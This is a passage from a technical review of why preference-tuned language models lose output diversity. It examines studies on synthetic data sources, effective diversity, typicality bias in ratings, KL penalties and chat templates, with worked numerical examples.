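| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 |

Most of the gain in quality therefore did not require making the wording less varied. TOFU was less successful on short instructions, where the average self-BLEU was 16.1 before tuning, 20.9 after TOFU and 43.6 after ordinary SFT.

The improvements are weaker evidence for the two suspected causes, because any loss function that discourages high confidence will tend to make answers more varied, regardless of what made them similar. In theory, a fully trained GEM model would be equivalent to an ordinary SFT model sampled at a higher temperature, although real training stops well before that point.

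### Does the number of teachers matter?

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to avoid data from only one or two teacher models. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared data sources more directly. They took about 15,000 questions with human answers and made versions with answers from either one model or four. They then tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat models on each version.

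The measure of the effect was the perplexity that the original Llama model assigned to the tuned model's answers. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices for each token that would make the text as surprising as it was. The table shows the results with source models about the same size as the tuned one.

| Source of the tuning answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
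| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that tuning a model on several sources can reduce the loss of variety. Models tuned on four sources were also better at predicting human-written answers than models tuned on one.

However, perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to the original model, not how much the answers differ from one another. A model that replied to everything with the same odd sentence could score very high. The single source was always a Llama model, and in the comparisons shown here it was the model being tuned, whereas the four-source data included three models from other families. Higher perplexity might therefore come from learning unfamiliar styles, and a single unfamiliar source might have had the same effect as four.

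## How much of the lost variety was error

A drop in diversity is a loss only if the missing answers were worth having. Developers want a tuned model to give its best answer, which may be the same every time. Paul Christiano made this objection in a comment under *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Suppose a user asks whether something is true, and the model puts the probability at 80%. A model that samples from what people might write will say "yes" four times in five and "no" otherwise. Christiano wrote that text-davinci-002 was intended to say "probably" every time.

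The varied answers are clearly worse here. If the 80% probability of "yes" is accurate, a model that says "yes" at random 80% of the time is right in 68% of cases ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), while one that always says "yes" is right in 80%. Answering "probably" would mislead nobody. People often lower a base model's temperature to get more reasonable answers, but Christiano noted that this causes other problems.

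Christiano also listed cases in which low entropy is harmful. A user may want to pick a favourite from several answers, take a majority vote over several chains of reasoning, or get a plausible continuation of ordinary text. A model that isn't competent enough to output "probably" may also output "yes" every time, which hides its uncertainty. Users could recover that uncertainty from a base model's token probabilities, but Christiano thought this would not work after tuning.

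Random numbers are another exception, because a reward model, like a rater, scores one answer at a time rather than the whole distribution. Christiano acknowledged this limitation and guessed that learning a sensible random strategy might take orders of magnitude more human labels. Another commenter suggested showing raters three answers from each model when choosing the strength of the KL penalty, at least for tasks such as story ideas.

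The objection that the lost variety was error is therefore strong for the question "are bugs real?" but weak for the number 97. For most other tasks, its strength depends on how good the discarded answers were.

### Counting only outputs that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured what they call effective semantic diversity. Let $V(g)$ be 1 if output $g$ is valid and 0 if it is not, and let $S(g)$ be its meaning. For $K$ outputs, the score is

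$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big|\{S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1\}\big|}{K}$$

A model earns nothing for invalid outputs or for repeats.

Their main test used programs, because a computer can check both conditions. They rewrote 108 competition problems to leave only a description of the input, so the model was free to compute anything from it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without error and returned something. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on every test. The team drew 32 programs per problem from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They also collected stories for 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini score their quality and similarity.

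The table compares preference-tuned models with models that had only SFT. It gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Positive values mean the preference-tuned models scored higher, and values beyond 0.8 in either direction count as large.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
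| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference tuning reduced ordinary diversity but raised effective diversity. For programs, the gain came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning, since DPO models did not differ significantly from SFT models. Base models had lower effective diversity than tuned ones.

When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, preference-tuned models still repeated themselves more than SFT models did (d = −1.31). The preference-tuned models' output was more varied overall because they wrote enough additional working programs to make up for the repeats. The standard for a working program was low, since one that merely counts its inputs would pass.

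For stories, the result depends heavily on how the formula weighs quality. It multiplies the quality scores of two stories by their dissimilarity, so quality counts twice. Suppose a base model's stories score 0.4 for quality and 0.8 for dissimilarity, while a tuned model's score 0.8 and 0.3. The base model gets 0.13 overall and the tuned model gets 0.19, even though its stories are much more alike. A different weighting could reverse the order, and the team did not check the judge's scores against human ones.

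Which model produces more variety also depends on the number of samples. For example, one model might write working programs 90% of the time, but of only 20 equally likely kinds, while another might write them 30% of the time, but of 1,000 equally likely kinds. In 32 attempts, the first would produce about 15 different kinds of working program and the second about 10. In 320 attempts, the first would produce all 20 of its kinds and the second about 92. A user who wants a few good ideas should choose the first model, while someone generating a large set of training data might prefer the second.

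### One long answer in place of several short ones

A tuned model could also keep the variety but put it in a single answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version. They drew five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial subjects and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice. They also gave the base model a prompt containing three example questions with good answers. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. Overlap is the share of word stems common to two answers to the same question.

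| | Base | Base with examples | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial: helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Controversial: overlap | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Open-ended: helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |
| Open-ended: overlap | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The chat model's answers were more alike, but also about eleven times as long as the base model's on the controversial questions and almost four times as long on the others. To find out what the chat answers left out, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how fully a chat answer covered the information in each base answer. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. One was a block of data in a computer format. The researchers concluded that tuning had removed little of value and had combined the useful content of several base answers into one.

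Answers to the controversial questions shifted in the same way. Most of the base model's answers said either "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's presented both sides. In the researchers' terms, this is a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views. Much as with Christiano's "probably", the user learns about the disagreement without having to ask five times.

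Presenting both sides is not always an improvement, though. For the question about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, a plain "no" is better than a balanced essay. The template that janus found for "are bugs real?" is a more absurd example of the same fault. An answer that covers both sides may also omit how common each view is.

The results with the example prompt also suggest that some of the similarity was unnecessary. On the controversial questions, the prompt gave the base model about 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness with about 30% of the increase in overlap. On the open-ended questions, it gave about two thirds of the gain with a little over half of the increase. Most of the improvement evidently did not require as much similarity as the chat model showed, though the last part may be the hardest to get without losing variety.

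### Subtracting the errors

Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from the narrowing of good answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They compared the Olmo 3 base model with its tuned versions, Think and Instruct. For each prompt, they computed the embedding distance among all sixteen outputs, $D_a$, and then among the correct ones alone, $D_c$, if there were at least two. If tuning had removed only errors, $D_a$ would fall and $D_c$ would stay the same. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is therefore

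$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

In an invented example, the base model has a diversity score of 0.40 on all outputs and 0.30 on correct ones, and the tuned model scores 0.15 on both. Diversity falls by 0.25 overall and by 0.15 among correct outputs, so narrowing among correct outputs accounts for 60% of the loss and the removal of errors for the other 40%.

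In their text, Karouzos and colleagues put the share of real narrowing at 83% on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable format requirements. They put it at 57–64% on maths, 38% on the programming problems in MBPP, and less than 10% on those in another set, HumanEval. Applying the formula to the scores they publish gives higher shares on most tasks:

| Task | Share in the text | Think, from the scores | Instruct, from the scores |
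|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Maths, three sets | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP | 38% | 65% | 62% |

In both sets of figures, real narrowing makes up most of the loss on IFEval and more than half on maths. For MBPP, the text implies that most of the lost variety was error, but the scores imply that most of it was real narrowing.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. By one of the paper's counts, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in sixteen attempts each, so the variety of its correct programs was measured on at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones with short, similar solutions. A weak model's correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems, so the same bias affects the other tasks to a lesser degree. It probably makes the base model's correct answers look less varied than they would be on the full set, and so understates the real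 narrowing.

IFEval has the opposite problem because it checks only whether an answer meets formatting requirements. A poor answer in the right format therefore counts as correct, and if tuning removes such answers, the calculation counts the improvement as narrowing.

Comparing program structure gives some independent support. The researchers broke each correct program into fragments of its syntax tree and measured the share of fragments that two programs did not have in common. On MBPP, this share fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, but on HumanEval only from 0.59 to 0.53. Tuning evidently narrowed the range of working solutions to MBPP considerably, though the HumanEval comparison again relies on few base-model solutions.

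Even a large share of the lost variety may not matter much if the total loss was small. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi Score of only 1.7, meaning they were as varied as 1.7 completely unrelated answers. Think's correct answers scored 1.3. Someone who needs the answer to a problem loses little if every correct solution follows the same steps.

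### The cost when people sample repeatedly

Repeated sampling was one of Christiano's exceptions, and on GSM8K it helped the base model far more than it helped Think. The base model solved 56.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 80.4% by a majority vote over sixteen attempts, a gain of 24 points. Voting added 0.4 points to Think's score, bringing it to 93.4%. Think is still the better choice for anyone who only wants correct answers, because a single attempt from it is more accurate than the base model's majority vote.

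Think gained less from voting than the base model did, partly because it had much less room to improve. But voting also removed a smaller share of its errors, 6% compared with 55% for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues also switched off Think's reasoning and compared it with a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt, but the reinforcement learning version had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

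The researchers conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. This can't be the direct cause of gains from voting, because all correct solutions to a maths problem give the same final number, however they reach it. Voting helps when a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same problem. If a model always solves 60% of the problems and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, voting doesn't change its score. If it instead has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, a vote over fifteen attempts raises its score to at least 79%, even if all its wrong answers agree. Some of the variety that the subtraction removes as error is therefore useful for voting.

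Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it lowered the base model's accuracy by 1.4 points and Think's by 1.7 compared with a single attempt, so tuning made little difference to this effect.

Variety is more useful when a user can check each attempt, as with a program that has tests, because one success is enough. On HumanEval, Instruct solved fewer problems than Think on the first attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but more within sixteen attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). On GSM8K, every model, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of problems at least once in sixteen attempts. Tuning had made the models more reliable on this benchmark without greatly extending what they could solve.

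### Stories and contested questions

Subtracting errors from the lost variety requires a rule for deciding which outputs are wrong, and no such rule exists for stories. A judge can rate them, as in the study by Shypula and colleagues, but any cutoff between an unusual story and a bad one depends on the judge's taste. A judge that prefers conventional stories would count the loss of strange ones as an improvement.

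Pairwise comparisons of stories don't show how much of the lost variety was error either. The judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, which is good evidence that a typical story had improved. But suppose that one in ten of a base model's stories were brilliant and the rest poor. A tuned model that always wrote the same decent story would win 90% of the comparisons, even though it never wrote a brilliant one.

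On contested questions, people disagree about which answers are errors, so removing the wrong ones would mean taking a side. Karouzos and colleagues add that the spread of a model's answers is a poor guide to the range of views in them. A model could drop a minority opinion and still word its answers in many ways, or it could give nearly identical answers that each mention every opinion. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to identify the views in each answer and compare them with the views people hold.

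## Typicality bias in preference data as an explanation

If judges prefer conventional stories, their preference can distort the scores in an experiment. It could also make models' answers more alike, because developers train models on similar judgements. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that typicality bias, a tendency to prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers, is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. The paper's title refers to a prompting method they propose as a remedy, but their explanation could be right even if the remedy failed.

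### Familiarity and reward

Several findings in psychology make a typicality bias plausible. People tend to like things more once they have seen them before (the mere-exposure effect), and ideas that come to mind easily seem more probable to them (the availability heuristic). They also tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better, and to examine a claim less critically when it fits what they already believe. These findings concern people in general, so Zhang and colleagues used them only to form a hypothesis about raters and then looked for the bias in preference data.

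To measure how conventional an answer is, they used the probability that a base model gives it. A base model learns from a huge amount of existing text, so an answer that resembles what people commonly write gets a high probability. They then modelled the reward as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that depends only on the prompt. The weight $\alpha$ measures the typicality bias and is zero if raters don't care how conventional an answer is. If it is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

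### The test on HelpSteer

HelpSteer is a public dataset in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and asked whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. For each answer they computed the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$, under a base model, and then fitted

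$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ rated more helpful than } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\bar\ell_i - \bar\ell_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They also fitted a version to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The odds ratio in the table is for a difference in typicality of one standard deviation.

| Base model | Pairs | $\alpha$ | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
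| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 | 1.83 |

All four estimates are far too large to be due to chance, but the bias is moderate. An odds ratio of 1.42 means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other answer wins about 59% of the time. The paper describes the effects in the full set as slightly smaller. This is true of $\alpha$, but an answer one standard deviation more typical wins about 64% of the time there, because typicality varies about twice as much between the answers in the full set.

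The test may not isolate typicality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. A clumsy sentence is less helpful and also less probable under a base model, so a rater who penalises it may be responding to quality rather than typicality. Length is another possible confounder, and the regression does not include it. A model's next tokens usually become more predictable as an answer goes on, which raises the average log-probability of long answers, and Zhang and colleagues mention that reward models can favour length.

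They also checked four other preference datasets, taking 2,500 pairs from each and using five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. Samples of this size have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the excess over 50% is real. But most of these datasets have no separate ratings for correctness, and the comparison does not adjust for it. The excess was generally greater with larger base models. Larger models may measure typicality better, or they may only be better at predicting correct statements.

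People compared the summaries in one dataset, while GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback. GPT-4's judgements are not evidence about human psychology, although a model trained on them could acquire the same typicality bias.

### How a taste becomes a sharper distribution

At the theoretical optimum of RLHF, the tuned model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Substituting the reward with typicality bias gives

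$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $\epsilon(x)/\beta$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The typicality term becomes a power of the reference probability, because

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

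With the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already in front, the total power is $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, so

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}$$

Among equally useful answers the first factor is also constant, so only $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$ remains. The tuned model's distribution is then the base model's raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose that four jokes are equally good and the base model tells them with the probabilities in the first row:

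| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| $\gamma = 4$ | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

With $\gamma = 2$, the first joke goes from 4 times as likely as the last to 16 times as likely. The order of the jokes stays the same however large $\gamma$ becomes. If all four jokes had started at a probability of 0.25, they would have stayed there, since typicality bias can only enlarge a preference the base model already has.

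#### Why 0.57 is not the α in the formula

The estimate from HelpSteer has to be converted before it can be used in the formula, because the formula contains the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so the estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.003. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, $\gamma$ would be about 1.06, and the first joke's share would rise only from 40% to 41%. Without the conversion, $\gamma$ would be 12.4 and the share would rise to 97%.

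A power so close to 1 can still have a large effect on long answers, because their total probabilities differ by very large factors. In the matched HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation of typicality corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35. At $\beta = 0.05$, that difference multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 1,100.

The HelpSteer result supports a positive $\alpha$, but these numbers do not predict how much a real model's outputs will narrow. The regression's scale comes from comparisons of helpfulness ratings, a developer may rescale rewards before training, and training may stop far from the optimum.

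The derivation also uses one symbol for two models. The model that measures typicality is a base model, while the reference in the KL penalty is normally the model after SFT. If they differ, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In this case, the tuned model's most likely answer can differ from the base model's. Suppose answer A is 50 times as likely as answer B after SFT, but B is 3 times as likely as A under the base model. With $\alpha/\beta = 1$, A is still about 17 times as likely as B in the tuned model.

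### Does the account fit text-davinci-002?

Asking for a random integer is a simple test of this explanation, because the number is nearly the whole answer. On janus's first prompt, typicality bias should have turned the base model's slight preference for 42 into a strong one. Instead, text-davinci-002 preferred 97. Raising the base model's probabilities to a positive power cannot produce this result, because it keeps them in the same order. On some other prompts, text-davinci-002 did favour 42, as the explanation predicts.

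The account might still hold if it includes the text after the number. A base model might follow 42 with any of several jokes and 97 with only a full stop, so the complete answer "97." could be more probable than any single answer containing 42. Nobody has reported the probabilities needed to check this.

Later models fit this explanation better. Llama 3.1 favoured 7 both before and after tuning, and OLMo 3 ranked the ten digits in much the same order, although no single power converts its base probabilities into its tuned ones. It is less clear whether text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, fits. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, it lacked the bias towards 97 and was not reliably less varied than its base model on random numbers. Perhaps raters don't care whether an integer is typical, so $\alpha$ is near zero for such requests. In that case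 typicality bias is compatible with the text-davinci-003 results but does not explain why any of the models favour particular numbers.

Typicality bias could have affected FeedME even though it used no reward model. If raters gave the top score of 7 to conventional samples more often than to equally good unusual ones, the selected samples would carry the same bias. This is an inference, since OpenAI did not publish the ratings. Over several rounds of selection, the bias could help make "there is no one answer" a stock reply, but it would not favor 97 over 42.

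#### Sharpening whole answers and sharpening tokens

Zhang and colleagues compare the effect of $\gamma$ to a change of temperature. This conflicts with janus's fourth claim, that the change in text-davinci-002 was more than a lower temperature, only for one-token answers, where raising the probabilities to the power $\gamma$ is exactly equivalent to sampling at temperature $1/\gamma$. For longer answers the two operations differ, because temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, while typicality bias sharpens the distribution over complete answers.

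Suppose a base model begins an answer with "Perhaps" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time. After "Perhaps" it chooses evenly among ten endings, and after "Certainly" it always uses the same one. Each complete answer that begins with "Perhaps" therefore has a probability of 6%, compared with 40% for the one that begins with "Certainly".

| | "Perhaps" | "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% |
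| Each token's probabilities squared (temperature 0.5) | 69% | 31% |
| Complete answers' probabilities squared ($\gamma = 2$) | 18% | 82% |

Sharpening the complete answers reverses which of the two openings is more likely. Raising the sampling temperature does not undo this reversal. At temperature 2, the model in the last row still begins with "Certainly" 68% of the time.

Typicality bias could therefore reorder tokens and produce a model that no temperature setting can repair, as janus described. It would also favour openings that leave few ways to continue, which resembles the template for "are bugs real?". So claim 4 does not rule out typicality bias for essays and stories. The comparison of random numbers is still evidence against it, because the two kinds of sharpening are nearly the same in that case.

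### Collapse without a taste for the typical

Zhang and colleagues present their account as a complement to explanations based on the training method. Under some of those explanations, a model's output would become less diverse even if raters had no bias.

#### Inheriting the reference model's leanings

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the premise that a model should give answers in proportion to people's preferences. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, a model that only maximises reward always gives the first. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

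The KL penalty prevents the model from always giving the majority's answer, but it also pulls the model toward the reference model's probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that the reward model implies. Suppose that raters prefer one answer by 60% to 40%, but the reference model gives it only 10% of the pair's probability. The tuned model's odds are then $\tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{3}{2}$, or 1 to 6, so it gives that answer about 14%. The reward in this example is already correct, so a better reward model would not change the result.

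Xiao and colleagues also sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. The reference models often put almost all of the pair's probability on one answer, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear. As the researchers point out, the probability of an exact wording falls steeply with its length, so two long answers can express the same view and have very different probabilities.

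Their remedy replaces most of the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. On Llama 2, with $\beta = 1$, it reduced the KL divergence between the model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. The reported entropy still fell, from 1.05 to 0.79. But the answers became more than twice as long, and the entropy figures appear to be per token, so complete answers may have become more varied.

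This theory explains why tuning fails to correct an uneven reference model. But tuning leaves the odds between two answers unchanged if their rewards are equal, so the tuned model can be narrower than its reference only if something makes the rewards differ. Typicality bias is one possible cause of such a difference.

#### The target of RLHF

A common explanation for the loss of diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT minimises the "forward" divergence, which penalises a model for missing any part of the target distribution. Reinforcement learning minimises the "reverse" divergence, which penalises a model only where it puts probability. A model can therefore do fairly well by covering only one peak. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper on reasoning models, attributes collapse to this "mode-seeking" behaviour.

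*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) disputes the view that the direction of the KL divergence determines whether a model's outputs lose diversity. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. The curve cannot match both, so the direction determines whether it settles on one peak or spreads across the two. A language model is much more flexible, and if it can match the target exactly, both directions lead to the same result. The paper shows this in a simulation, though the direction might still affect a real model that stops training early.

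They attribute the problem to the target distribution, which often has only one high peak. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$ makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which answer wins. In one of their simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. The common answer was about seven times as probable at the start. The two are equally likely in the tuned model only when

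$$\beta = \frac{1 - 0.75}{-4.05 - (-5.95)} \approx 0.13$$

where the denominator is the difference between their log-probabilities. Above that value the common answer leads, and below it the rarer one does. Adjusting $\beta$ can therefore exchange one favourite for another without keeping both.

This analysis complements the typicality bias explanation by explaining how a small bias could matter. A light KL penalty magnifies any difference in reward, whether it comes from typicality, real quality or a random error in the reward model.

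#### One or two

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer with either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. It was usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

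This reward did not depend on raters' preferences, so collapse can occur without typicality bias. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' theory, equal rewards should preserve the starting odds between 1 and 2, so the runs ended far from the theoretical optimum unless those odds were already extreme. The runs that settled on 2 are especially hard to explain as sharpening of the starting model's preferences. Something in training must have favoured one number over the other.

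#### A feedback loop during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose such a process. A model learns more from answers that it gives more often. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then under idealized training

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

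Suppose that the answers 1 and 2 are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while a wrong answer earns 0. The two correct answers have the same advantage over the average reward, but the more common one gets the larger update and so becomes even more common. If the model starts with 30% on 1, 20% on 2 and 50% on the wrong answer, the equation implies that the split between the correct answers goes from 60–40 to about 83–17 by the time errors have fallen to 1%, and to about 93–7 by the time they reach 0.1%.

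Sinha and colleagues argue that this makes collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards and regardless of a KL penalty, but both claims are too strong. If every possible answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the odds do not change. The loop needs some worse answers to keep the average reward down, so it should have little effect on a request for a random integer once the model reliably answers with an integer. A KL penalty changes the objective and pulls equally rewarded answers back towards their original odds. It may be too weak to prevent collapse in a real run, but the equation does not show that it must fail.

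Their experiments show the loop's likely effect in a simple setting. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a model trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm, put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus. The researchers then divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, which removes the advantage of being common. The model then covered all four regions, and its distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

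### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes could operate in one training run. Raters could slightly favour conventional answers, a light KL penalty could magnify that preference, and the feedback loop could add to it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preference data would remove neither typicality bias nor the concentration built into the objective. More data would help only with the part of the diversity loss that comes from estimating preferences badly.

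The explanations differ on which of several equally good answers a tuned model would favor, and on what removing typicality from the reward would do.

| Cause | Likely winner | Effect of removing typicality from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | The base model's favourite, in every run | Much of the variety returns |
| Errors in the reward model | Whichever answer it overrates, in most runs that use it | Little change |
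| Feedback during training | Usually the starting model's favourite, sometimes another | Little change |

To test the last column, researchers could train two reward models on the same comparisons, but balance the data for one of them so that the preferred answer is the more probable one in exactly half of the pairs at each level of quality. They would then tune copies of one SFT model against each reward model, with the same algorithm and penalty and with several random seeds. They would also train a third reward model on data balanced for an irrelevant property, to check whether any rebalancing restores variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias and derived its consequences but did not report such an experiment.

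Varying $\beta$ would provide another test. Under typicality bias, $\gamma - 1$ should halve when $\beta$ doubles, as long as training gets close to the optimum. In the only relevant evidence so far, variety fell when Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$ as far as 1, where $\gamma$ should be close to 1, so the formula evidently does not describe their runs.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues comes closer to removing typicality, although they designed it for another purpose. For answers above a quality threshold, their method sets rewards that cancel the differences in the answers' probabilities under the reference model. It also discards the original reward differences among those answers, including any that come from typicality bias. They applied it to creative requests, using the chat model Qwen3-1.7B and a reward model trained to predict preferences.

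| Training | Word variety (EAD) | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, two algorithms | 0.50–0.51 | 0.192–0.193 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Modified reward, two versions | 0.54–0.57 | 0.186–0.193 | 4.1–4.6 |

The modified reward produced more varied wording and perhaps slightly more kinds of answer, but it did not recover the lost embedding distance. If reward differences among good answers had caused most of that loss, we would expect some recovery. However, the method works only on the answers in each training batch, and the starting model had already been post-trained, so it may have lost much of its variety before the experiment began.

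That earlier loss is a problem for typicality bias as a general explanation. Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during SFT, when no rater or reward model was comparing its answers. The tuned models that wrote much of its SFT data could still have passed on a bias toward conventional answers from their own preference tuning. A test would compare SFT on their answers with SFT on equally good answers to the same prompts from models that had never gone through preference tuning.

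## Prompts that restore variety

Users who cannot retrain a model can still change its prompt. janus had two early successes with text-davinci-002, the Python prompt for random numbers and the varied examples for describing letters. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports that the Python prompt worked much less well when the same code appeared inside a conversation. Each example in the letter prompt took a different approach and mentioned only the parts that the letter has.

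janus did not count how often either prompt worked. But the weaker result inside a conversation is worth following up, because chatbots receive every request in that format.

### The cost of the chat format

Chatbot software wraps each user message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Developers use the same markers in post-training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions on nine tasks, with and without the template. Removing the template increased variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table shows embedding distances among ten stories per prompt at temperature 1.

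| Model | Reddit story ideas, with / without template | Short everyday stories, with / without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.37 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT only | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.56 |

The template does not account for all of the lost variety. On the Reddit ideas, the Tulu model, which had SFT but no preference tuning, was more varied with the template than any of the other models were without it.

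The exact markers mattered little. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless strings, or kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant", the models recovered only part of the variety. Any text that resembles dialogue seems to bring back the behaviour learned in tuning, which would explain why janus's Python prompt lost most of its effect inside a conversation.

Telling a model to be creative was a poor substitute for removing the template. With a small Llama model, the request raised the embedding distance on Reddit story ideas only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 without the template. It also lowered the entropy of recommended book titles from 2.15 to 0.95. The request clearly helped only with travel recommendations, which were more varied than those produced by the bare instruction.

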